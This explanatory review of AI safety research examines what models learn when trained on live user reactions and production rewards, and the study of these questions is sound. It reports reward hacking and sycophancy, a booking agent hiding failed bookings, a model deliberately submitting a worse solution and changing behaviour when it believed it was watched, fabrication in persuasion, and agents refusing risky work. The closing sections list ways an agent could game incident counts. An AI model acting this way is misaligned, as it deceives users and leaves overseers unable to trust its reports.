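Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a model can keep earning high reward without any concept of reward. Mallen and Shlegeris describe this view as one in which reward "chisels" patterns into the model that apply in particular contexts. Their example, taken from Turner, is a pattern that makes the model reach for rubbish when rubbish appears near the centre of its view. Training strengthened this pattern because picking up rubbish earned reward, but the pattern involves only rubbish, not reward.

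The training rule fits this view because it works without the model observing the reward, predicting it or having it as a goal. It can also strengthen patterns that accompanied success without causing it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measured this with an equation from evolutionary biology. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait $\bar{z}$ into two parts:

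$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar{w}}$$

Here the population is the model's attempts, $z$ is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, and $w$ is how much selection favours that attempt. The first part is selection, and the second is transmission, meaning changes in the trait as it passes on. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked features of its internal activity. They held each attempt's trait score fixed so that only selection remained.

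A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it increased or decreased, though the size and course of the change varied between features. A feature can correlate with reward whether it helped the model solve the problem or was just present when the model solved it. The rewards came from correct answers, but if the same process applies to production rewards, an agent could pick up traits that have no effect on incidents.

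Mallen and Shlegeris accept that training may build a model out of narrow patterns. They reply that seeking reward is itself a pattern, useful in every context where the model can identify what earns reward. Once a model has this pattern, training will keep strengthening it for the same reason it strengthens any other useful pattern.

A model could also aim at something close to reward. In one of their examples, an agent aims to raise the reward recorded in a log file. If its best option is to pass the tests, it does well in training, because passing raises both the logged number and the number used in training. If it can edit the log directly, it may do that instead, and training no longer favours it. Similarly, an agent might aim to lower the incident count on the shop's dashboard. Improving the service would lower both that count and the one used in training, while editing the dashboard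 would help the agent in training only if training used the same records.

An agent could have no concept of reward and still plan carefully to lower the incident count. A manipulated alert does the shop the same damage whether or not the agent treats reward as its goal. That distinction matters more for predicting what the agent does after the company changes the reward or stops training.

Training could also change a model's beliefs without changing its goals. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a well-intentioned model that loses reward for refusing to hard-code the answer a faulty test expects. It might learn to want to cheat, or to believe that the developers want the answer hard-coded. An agent rewarded after silencing alerts might likewise conclude that the shop prefers them silenced. That agent would stop if the engineers convinced it otherwise, whereas an agent that wanted a low alert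 count might continue as long as silencing alerts lowered the count.

Several things could keep a model from seeking reward even when doing so would score best. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the reward hacks available to them, and so stay closer to the behaviour they learned from text. Acting on habit is also faster than reasoning about what a grader will reward. Early training may also affect what a model tries later, since a model caught using a crude trick might never try the subtle version. But training might still favour reward-seeking, because a single general motive might take fewer parameters to represent than hundreds of special cases.

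These considerations aren't enough to predict what the agent would learn. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, acknowledges an important omission, the possibility that a model might revise its motives by reflecting on them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) observes that discussion of why traits become more common in training still relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and proposes a way to measure the pressures involved.

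### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that does what its developer intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research changed what models believed, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on those documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.

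If both copies write the same code, their beliefs about the grader made no difference, but if each follows the preference it believes the grader has, its behaviour depends on that belief. The preferences were about harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice made the code better. The researchers trained the beliefs into the copies because a model might not believe such a claim in its instructions, or might recognise it as a test.

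The first test of the method used three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each trained to please a different authority. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it was less reliable for the version trained to please users, with results that leaned slightly towards the grader.

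The team then applied it to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

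In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the work only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Early in training, the model had roughly twice the odds of breaking its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion rather than honesty. Late in training, it had about 68 times the odds. The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the large change came from convincing it that the grader rewards honesty. The gap also widened on a second task, where the model could falsify reports.

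A fixed habit of breaking promises would not have responded to the documents in this way, so the result is evidence that reinforcement learning can make behaviour depend on beliefs about reward. This goes beyond the behaviour claim. But the increase over training was small and mixed on one set of agentic programming exercises, which resemble a coding agent's daily work more than short problems do. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the models may have recalled the documents less often on those exercises.

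The experiment also concerned automated graders, not production rewards. A model needs information about what such a grader checks to satisfy it, but an agent trying to lower an incident count by influencing an on-call engineer would have to predict what she will notice, what she will conclude and whether she will then write anything down.

Other models have made predictions of that sort. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model predicted how a person would react to its work and changed the work to avoid that reaction, though not in response to a production reward.

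Models don't always write such reasoning down. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was contributing to its score. People who read an agent's reasoning may therefore miss some of its planning, and training on user feedback may distort what the agent writes.

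Elaborate reasoning also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. OpenAI describes a model that may correctly recognise a test of its alignment, where it should refuse dangerous instructions, and still conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. A coding agent that planned around its reward could cause damage by guessing the reward wrongly, for example by hiding failures that didn't affect its score.

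### Does reward hacking spread?

An agent that learns to cheat in one setting may learn only that trick, or something more general about pursuing scores. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) studies this question. "Production" refers to Anthropic's own training process, so the study doesn't test rewards from telemetry or live users. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training, as models come to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task.

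Their own method gives some idea of how far the change can spread. They took two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack, and tested whether beliefs about the grader affected a choice unrelated to cheating, between two ways of writing a list in Python. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 percentage points before the hacking training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

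Reward hacking can also be limited to one context. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that Anthropic researchers found a model that pursued reward hacks when coding but behaved as intended in chat. A company that tested such an agent only in conversation would miss the reward hacking.

The wording of the task during training also matters. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer changes the training instructions to match the behaviour the reward encourages, for instance by permitting the hack, which can partly prevent the misaligned behaviour from spreading. The reward is the same under either set of instructions, so the reward alone doesn't determine what the model learns, which gives some support to Turner's side of the dispute. A coding agent told to minimise recorded incidents might learn something different from silencing an alert than one told to keep customers safe.

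### Real environments, tests and future versions

An agent that plans would also act differently depending on where it thinks it is. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production, trying tricks in the simulated environment to get a better reward. He gave no measurements, and he was talking about training in simulated environments rather than training on production rewards.

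If the reward comes only from the simulation, a model that can distinguish simulation from production gains no reward by using its tricks on real customers. A production reward would remove that protection, because tricks could then earn reward in production too. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly argue that it is normally unclear what a reward-seeking model would do once training stops, but a model trained throughout deployment can keep seeking reward.

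Some recent models change their behaviour when told it is being measured. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models in an environment designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of attempts, and in 53% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%.

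Fable 5.1's behaviour looks more like a habit, since the new information barely affected it. Fable 5.2 may have predicted that somebody would look, or taken the line as a hint to behave well. peralice describes the work as very tentative, based on only a couple of days' research. The test did not cover the rewards used to train these models, so its results can't connect the change to production data.

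Models can also reason about their own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report noticing this in transcripts from standard evaluations of the language model GLM-5.3. The tasks didn't mention training or future models, but the model sometimes considered that its output might become training data, and that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later. It then took this into account when deciding what to do.

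Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. In their examples, the model appeared to protect goals that it believed its developers shared. The same reasoning could help a model with bad goals keep them by behaving well during training. The transcripts came from evaluations, not from training on production rewards. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning, but they did not observe it developing.

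Such reasoning would be accurate under live training, since each new Composer checkpoint learned from the behaviour of the last. An agent that understood this could let an edit be rejected today to influence the version that works with the same engineer tomorrow. Training on separate sessions doesn't reward the earlier version for that influence, so it would not directly teach the agent to do this. But a model that had learned elsewhere to reason about training could still do it. Højmark and Newman strongly urge any developer who finds this reasoning during training to disclose it publicly.

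## What have models learned when trained on users' reactions?

When Cursor trained Composer on live users' reactions, the model learned to avoid bad scores by making broken tool calls and by asking questions instead of making risky edits. Neither behavior required changing what a developer believed. In experiments with chatbots and simulated customers, models rewarded for people's approval learned to lie about their work and to single out the people most likely to reward them for it.

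### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Composer works through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained a malformed call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer began to make malformed calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

Suppose a finished task earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and a discarded one in effect earns 0. A genuine attempt with probability $p$ of success then earns, on average,

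$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

so breaking the call pays whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor's repair was to keep the broken calls and count them as negative examples. In this illustration they now earn −1, and an attempt with any chance of success does better than that.

A discarded example adds nothing to the update, so training never directly strengthened broken calls. The habit probably grew because genuine attempts at hard tasks mostly failed, and training made them less likely. The probabilities of all the agent's options must add up to one, so an option that training never discourages gains some of the probability that the others lose.

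The second loophole was harder to close because asking clarifying questions is often the right behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to answer risky requests with questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, but didn't publish the new formula.

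Any repair has to set a sensible penalty for asking a question. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one earns −1, and each question loses 0.3. If a request is ambiguous, and the answer would raise the chance of a good edit from 40% to 80%, asking first earns 0.3 on average and editing at once earns −0.2. If the request was already clear, and the answer would raise the chance only from 40% to 45%, asking first earns −0.4, which is worse than editing at once. With no penalty for questions, the agent can ask about the clear request and then never edit, which earns 0, while editing would earn less than 0 on average.

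Meta found that users' reactions can also discourage a model from asking questions. *CharacterFlywheel*, its paper on training social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that people often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers above questions. Whether training on users' reactions produces too many questions or too few depends on how the company turns those reactions into scores.

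### Do users report the hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulation, but they expect users' complaints to expose each hack the way a bug report would. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is correct, but both loopholes existed because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

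Users also played a smaller part in Cursor's two cases than this argument suggests. Cursor discovered that the model was asking too many questions by watching the rate of editing, which it could have measured just as easily in a simulation. Developers left with a broken tool call may well have complained, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the complaints couldn't affect the reward. Cursor's staff had to find each fault and rewrite the reward, and until they did, every round of training could make the behaviour more common.

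OpenAI had a similar result with far more users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were geared to pleasing people at the expense of honesty or their interests. They flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

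Users exposed the problem only after the release. Beforehand, OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could have settled the disagreement, so it went with the users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

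OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people enjoy at first and regret later. But it would also lengthen the attribution window, so an agent could earn credit for making people depend on it.

The episode is stronger evidence that A/B tests can favour a flawed model than that the thumbs-up reward caused the flaw. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no experiment that varied the thumbs-up reward alone. An A/B test favoured the model, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. Cursor also uses A/B tests to decide which version of its agent is better.

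Live testing worked better for Meta. Its team trained a reward model on annotators' judgements of which response was more engaging, then trained the chatbot to score well on it. In most successful versions, the reward model scored the new chatbot's responses above the old one's in 50% to 65% of comparisons. For version 12, that figure reached 70.7% on real users' conversations but dropped to 43.7% on internal testers' conversations. In a week-long A/B test, a measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%, while a measure of how many people engaged barely changed. The team concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The team now aims for about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

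Meta's test could catch this failure because Meta wanted engagement. A version that raised engagement by flattering people would have passed. The team did see that danger in the thumbs-up data. People tended to react at the end of a conversation, among the thanks and good wishes, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learned to favour flattery. The team did not use these predictions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, only to help rank candidate responses for the training data. A coding agent scored on developers' reactions could benefit from the same bias by ending each session with a warm summary.

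Some habits spread during training even when they don't affect the reward. In another of Meta's experiments, the team deleted every emoji before the reward model scored a response. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes the increase to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A strange new habit in an agent trained on user data therefore doesn't prove that users rewarded it.

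### An agent that hid its failed bookings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when users miss something important and so can't complain about it. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and had it talk with simulated users. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

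The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then updated the model with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a method that learns from ratings of single answers rather than comparisons between two. They collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising. Cursor's live training also uses fresh data from the current model in each round.

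In one of four settings, the model was a booking assistant. A user might ask for three tickets to a Broadway show and give the date and theatre. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error. The user sees the assistant's messages but not the tool call or its result. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error.

Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to hide that the booking had failed. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. At other times it asked for more details, as if it had never called the tool.

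This setting is the closest of the four to coding, because a coding agent also uses tools whose output the developer may never read. At the shop, an agent might run the test for double charges, see it time out, and report that the fix works. Unlike the simulated user, the developer could open the log, but if she reads only the agent's last message, she is in much the same position.

Two features of the experiment made lying unusually attractive. The tool failed every time, so the assistant could never get a good rating by making a real booking. The conversation also ended after two turns, long before the user could discover at the theatre that they had no ticket. A coding agent can often get approval by doing the work, and a developer whose fix fails the same afternoon can still report it. Coding is more like the experiment when the failure appears late, as when a retry rule overloads the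 payment service on Saturday.

Williams and colleagues then tried to keep the lies out of the training data by having a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and veto those it judged harmful. It could see the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. The filter stopped the assistant from learning to claim false successes, but the assistant instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed. A coding agent could do the same by convincing a developer that she doesn't need the feature it failed to build.

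Letting the model reason in a private scratchpad also changed the form of the deception. The model typically invented booking details when it had no scratchpad. When it had one, it invented nothing but still left out the error, so a check for false statements would have passed those messages.

### Telling users apart

In the other three settings, the simulated users rewarded validation. Some users in a therapy-style chat wanted encouragement to drink, gamble or steal, and the trained models gave it. Others asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and gave better ratings later if they had gone ahead. The models played down the risks to them. A third group asked political questions that revealed their own views, and the models agreed with them, however extreme the view.

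Few real users would behave like this, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful validation, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else sound advice.

Some of those users came with notes describing them as gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the model also learned to use less obvious cues. In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable and differed from the others only in their favourite colour, it learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue. When both groups opened with identical messages, so that the model could tell them apart only as the conversation went on, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the rest.

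The same logic applies when some developers check their agent's work and others don't. Suppose a false claim of success gets a reward of 1 from a developer who doesn't check and −2 from one who does, while admitting failure gets −0.5 from either.

| Policy when a task fails | Average reward if 90% of developers check |
|---|---|
| Claim success to everyone | −1.7 |
| Admit failure to everyone | −0.5 |
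| Claim success only to those who don't check | −0.35 |

Lying to every developer is a bad policy when some of them check the agent's work, but an agent that can tell who checks could still lie to the rest. It can often tell from the conversation, since some developers ask how a change works or paste in test results, while others just type "next". None of the four settings involved coding, so it is untested whether training on developers' reactions would teach an agent to use these cues.

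This sort of behaviour is hard to see in averages. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Cursor's reported fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is also an average across all users, and would look the same whether the agent had improved for all developers or learned to reassure a few.

Adding safety examples to the training data made harmful behaviour harder to detect. Even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, while the model's results on standard tests improved. Filtering the data helped more in that setting, but not reliably. The filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce harmful ones from the borderline cases that got through.

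### The reasons the models gave

Williams and colleagues also asked the therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, its notes said that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, but it still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 responses. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" because the model's arguments favoured whatever training had rewarded.

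Some of the reasoning does mention effects on the user. In one case, the model wrote that it needed to validate a man's beliefs to keep him coming back. This is poor evidence that it was planning around his future behaviour, because the model was repeatedly prompted to name the motives behind its motives and may have produced one to satisfy the request. The researchers also warn that written reasoning may not reflect what drives a reply.

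The distortion is a problem for people who supervise agents either way. If a similar effect occurred in coding, an agent trained to please developers might explain that it left out a failed test to avoid confusing them. The agent would seem considerate to a reviewer, and its explanation would be less useful as a warning than an openly selfish one.

These experiments used small models from 2024 and simulated users designed to reward harmful behavior, though the effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm, so the study provides little evidence about manipulation that takes longer to work.

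### Rewards for winning people over

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them.

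El and Zou used two training methods. The simpler one taught the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the resulting messages for several kinds of misbehaviour, and the table shows the percentage it flagged.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Imitating winners | Also predicting comments |
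|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
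| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Misbehaviour rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the product description for a watch case didn't include the material, but the trained model advertised the case as soft, flexible silicone.

Models that did better with their audience did not always become more deceptive. Llama's posts became more popular after training, while disinformation in them fell by 14.7% with one method and 28.9% with the other. In sales, Qwen's trained versions misrepresented products more often than the original did, but won barely more than half of their contests against it.

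Most of the changes are small in absolute terms, and the study's summary makes them look neater than they are by pairing a 4.9% gain in vote share for Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation for Qwen. The "sales" figure also measures how far a model's share of wins exceeded 50%, not purchases. A test with people supports the simulation here. They preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%.

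In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models directly for persuasion. The models played the prosecutor in criminal trials from the records of London's Old Bailey, dated 1674 to 1913. Another language model played the juror and reported its belief in the defendant's guilt after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the change in that belief. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims the prosecutor made up.

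Training made the models better at persuading a juror who began with only a 10% belief in guilt. The average shift in the juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of two models and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also misrepresented evidence and pressed the juror to change its mind more often. These tactics were among those most strongly associated with larger shifts, though logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. The models also made up more claims in two settings outside their training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

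The models were not always lying, because training had also made them worse at recognising their own fabrications. When the researchers asked the models whether their fabricated claims were true, later versions accepted more of the claims than earlier versions did, even though claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false. Extra training in spotting fabrications made the models nearly perfect at it, but they used misaligned tactics almost as often as before.

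Telling the models which tactics to avoid worked at first, but the effect wore off during training. In some cases a model's reasoning showed that it knew the rules, but its argument still broke them. Penalizing each forbidden tactic worked better. It reduced the number of forbidden tactics by 56.7% in the smaller model and 55.3% in the larger, but belief shifts then grew by only about a quarter. Examples of honest argument from a stronger model improved this trade-off. However, the same language model acted as both the juror and the judge of forbidden tactics, so the prosecutors may have partly learned what that model failed to notice.

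The prosecutor could earn its reward only by changing a juror's mind. A coding agent can also please a developer with working code, so it should gain less from fabrication, and we can't use the rates from these trials to predict rates in coding. At the end of training, nearly every argument to the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% of those to a neutral juror. This suggests that hard cases deserve more attention than average ones. For a coding agent, the equivalent of a stubborn juror might be a sceptical reviewer combined with a task that the agent can't complete.

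### Code that looked right

Code is easier to check than a sales pitch or a legal argument because a developer can run it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how much that helps. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that stands in for people's judgement. The researchers first found that computer science and engineering students wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program when checking code. Each problem in the study had an average of 34 tests, and the researchers then rewarded a model whenever its program passed the two easiest.

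This reward correlated with the students' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The researchers trained the model with it, then gave ten experienced Python programmers ten minutes to judge each program. The programmers could run the code and write their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Before training | After training |
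|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs judged correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programmers approved the trained model's work 14.3 percentage points more often, although the work was hardly more likely to be correct. They put slightly more effort into checking its programs, spending 558 seconds on each instead of 540 and writing a few more tests.

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read. The programmers evaluating them therefore relied more on testing, but the programs often passed every test the programmers wrote. In one pair of wrong answers, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full tests but failed the first test its evaluator tried. The program written after training passed only 26.8%, but its evaluator judged it correct.

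No person reacted to the model during its training, so it could not have learned from those reactions what impresses people. It may simply have learned to write programs that pass easy tests because it was rewarded for passing them. This makes the result less like manipulation but more worrying for ordinary coding, because it can happen without a deceptive plan. Training on live reactions might not have the same effect, since developers use code for longer than ten minutes and run into some of its faults later.

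When Wen and colleagues trained on the full set of tests instead, the model became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often. A coding company can train on tests this way, but a company training a therapy chatbot mostly can't. The chatbot results should therefore apply to coding agents most where there are no good tests and the only feedback is the developer's impression, as with an explanation, a design choice or a claim about work she can't easily inspect.

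Developers may also not check an agent's code even when they can. The students earned a bonus for finding mistakes in short programs, while a developer who asks an agent for a whole feature may have thousands of lines to review and a deadline. About half of SWE-chat's sessions in early September were vibe coding, and the more code an agent writes, the more the developer's reaction depends on the agent's summary.

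### Developers and end users

Neither source of evidence on developers shows whether training on their real reactions makes a model more misleading. Composer learned from real developers' reactions, but Cursor's account includes no measure of whether its messages became more misleading. Cursor's measures, lasting edits and fewer complaints, would improve if Composer wrote either better code or more convincing summaries. Wen and colleagues measured whether programmers were misled, but they trained their model with a reward that only imitated programmers.

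Few companies could have produced the missing evidence by accident. Qwen describes the use of user feedback in coding agents as still largely passive and offline, meaning that developers extract signals from old logs, which the model being trained can't influence.

The evidence is even weaker for the people who use the finished software. None of these experiments trained a coding agent on what end users did with its software. El and Zou's simulated shoppers are the closest case, but they read a pitch written for them and chose on the spot. A shopper at a checkout, by contrast, sees only a page with a gift-wrap box already ticked, and the shop records a slightly larger sale.

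A developer reviews the agent's change before it reaches that shopper, which may or may not help. She can see the ticked box in the proposed change and refuse it. But the shop also wants the sale, so she has less reason to object to the box than to a false report about her own tests. If the reward came from sales, the agent could no longer learn much from her approval about whether the shopper had been treated fairly.

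A coding agent could also build the targeting into the product. The therapy model had to identify vulnerable people one conversation at a time, but an agent that writes a shop's checkout could add a rule that ticks the gift-wrap box only for customers who have never unticked it. The rule would keep working after the agent had finished.

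## What would an agent rewarded on incident rates learn to do?

An agent rewarded for keeping recorded incidents low would probably learn some good engineering and some ways to keep faults from being recorded, because both lower the count. The closest experiments trained agents on simulated faults or on the cost of running a service, so this prediction rests mainly on what the reward would favour and on how models behave when given a target in their instructions.

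### Seven ways to lower the count

Suppose the checkout agent loses a point for each incident the shop records within two weeks of a change. The checkout still charges some customers twice when the payment provider is slow. The agent could fix the cause by giving each order a unique number, so the provider can recognise a repeated charge and reject it.

The agent could also add a safe fallback. When the payment provider doesn't answer in time, the checkout would tell the shopper that the payment is pending and confirm it later instead of charging again. This usually helps, but it can hide problems if nobody tracks how often it happens. If one in five orders ends up pending, the checkout hasn't crashed, but many shoppers won't know whether they have bought anything.

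Refusing risky work also lowers the incident count. If an engineer asks for a new payment method, an agent that declines, or keeps asking for more detail, causes no incident. Cursor's Composer learned to put off risky edits in a similar way. Sandbox tests discourage refusal because an empty patch fails them. Incident rates alone don't, so a production reward would also need to give credit for finished work. The size of that credit relative to the incident penalty determines how cautious the agent becomes. If a finished change adds 1 to the reward and an incident subtracts 30, the agent does better on average by refusing any change with more than a 1 in 30 chance of causing an incident.

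An agent rewarded for a low percentage of failed deployments can also lower that percentage by making more deployments. Two failures in 40 deployments is 5%. If the agent splits the same work into 100 deployments and still causes two failures, the rate falls to 2%. Small deployments are often good practice, but here they improve the agent's reward without reducing the number of failures.

The agent could also *swallow exceptions*, which means writing code that catches an error and carries on without dealing with it. If the payment call fails, the checkout might still show a confirmation page. The error never reaches the monitoring system, and the shop either ships goods nobody paid for or takes money for an order that never reaches the warehouse.

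Some incidents count only if an engineer rates them as serious. The agent could describe the double charges as "a delay in payment confirmation", and the engineer might then rate the incident as minor, so it wouldn't affect the reward.

An agent could also move failures to another team's service. For example, it could make the checkout send all failed payments to the payment team's queue instead of handling them, so that the alerts go off there. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, notes that retries and queues can make the service suffering from a fault look worse than the one that caused it. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents look after small web applications while faults keep arriving. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76%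 of alerts could belong to more than one active fault. The benchmark overlaps its faults on purpose, so a typical shop would have less ambiguity, though it might come close on a busy Saturday.

Finally, the agent could delay a failure until the attribution window has closed. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a new version of a payment service stores data in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, payments slow down, and the checkout's retries add more traffic. Restarting the service helps for a while but leaves the fault in place. If the cache takes ten days to fill the memory, doubling the memory would delay the crash until about day 20. With a two-week attribution window, the crash would then not reduce the agent's reward.

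| What the agent does | Does it help the shop? | Would unit tests notice? | What would reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the cause | Yes | Only if one simulates a slow provider | Fewer double charges in the provider's records |
| Adds a safe fallback | Usually | Only if one covers the fallback | How many orders use it, and how many of those are completed |
| Refuses risky changes | Sometimes | Yes, if they cover the missing feature | Requests completed and time taken |
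| Swallows exceptions | No | Rarely, and some failing tests may start to pass | Orders without payments, and payments without orders |
| Lowers an incident's severity | Only if the first rating was too high | No | Refunds and number of customers affected |
| Moves failures to another service | Rarely | No, if they use a stand-in for that service | The share of shoppers who manage to pay, whichever service fails |
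| Delays failures past the window | Only by buying time | No | Growth in memory use and queues, and later incidents traced to the change |

The shop could cover several rows by following every attempted purchase from start to finish and comparing the result with the provider's records. This check would catch swallowed errors, understated incidents and failures that had moved to another service. It would miss refused work, because a checkout that never changes can still run well, and it would miss delayed failures until they happened.

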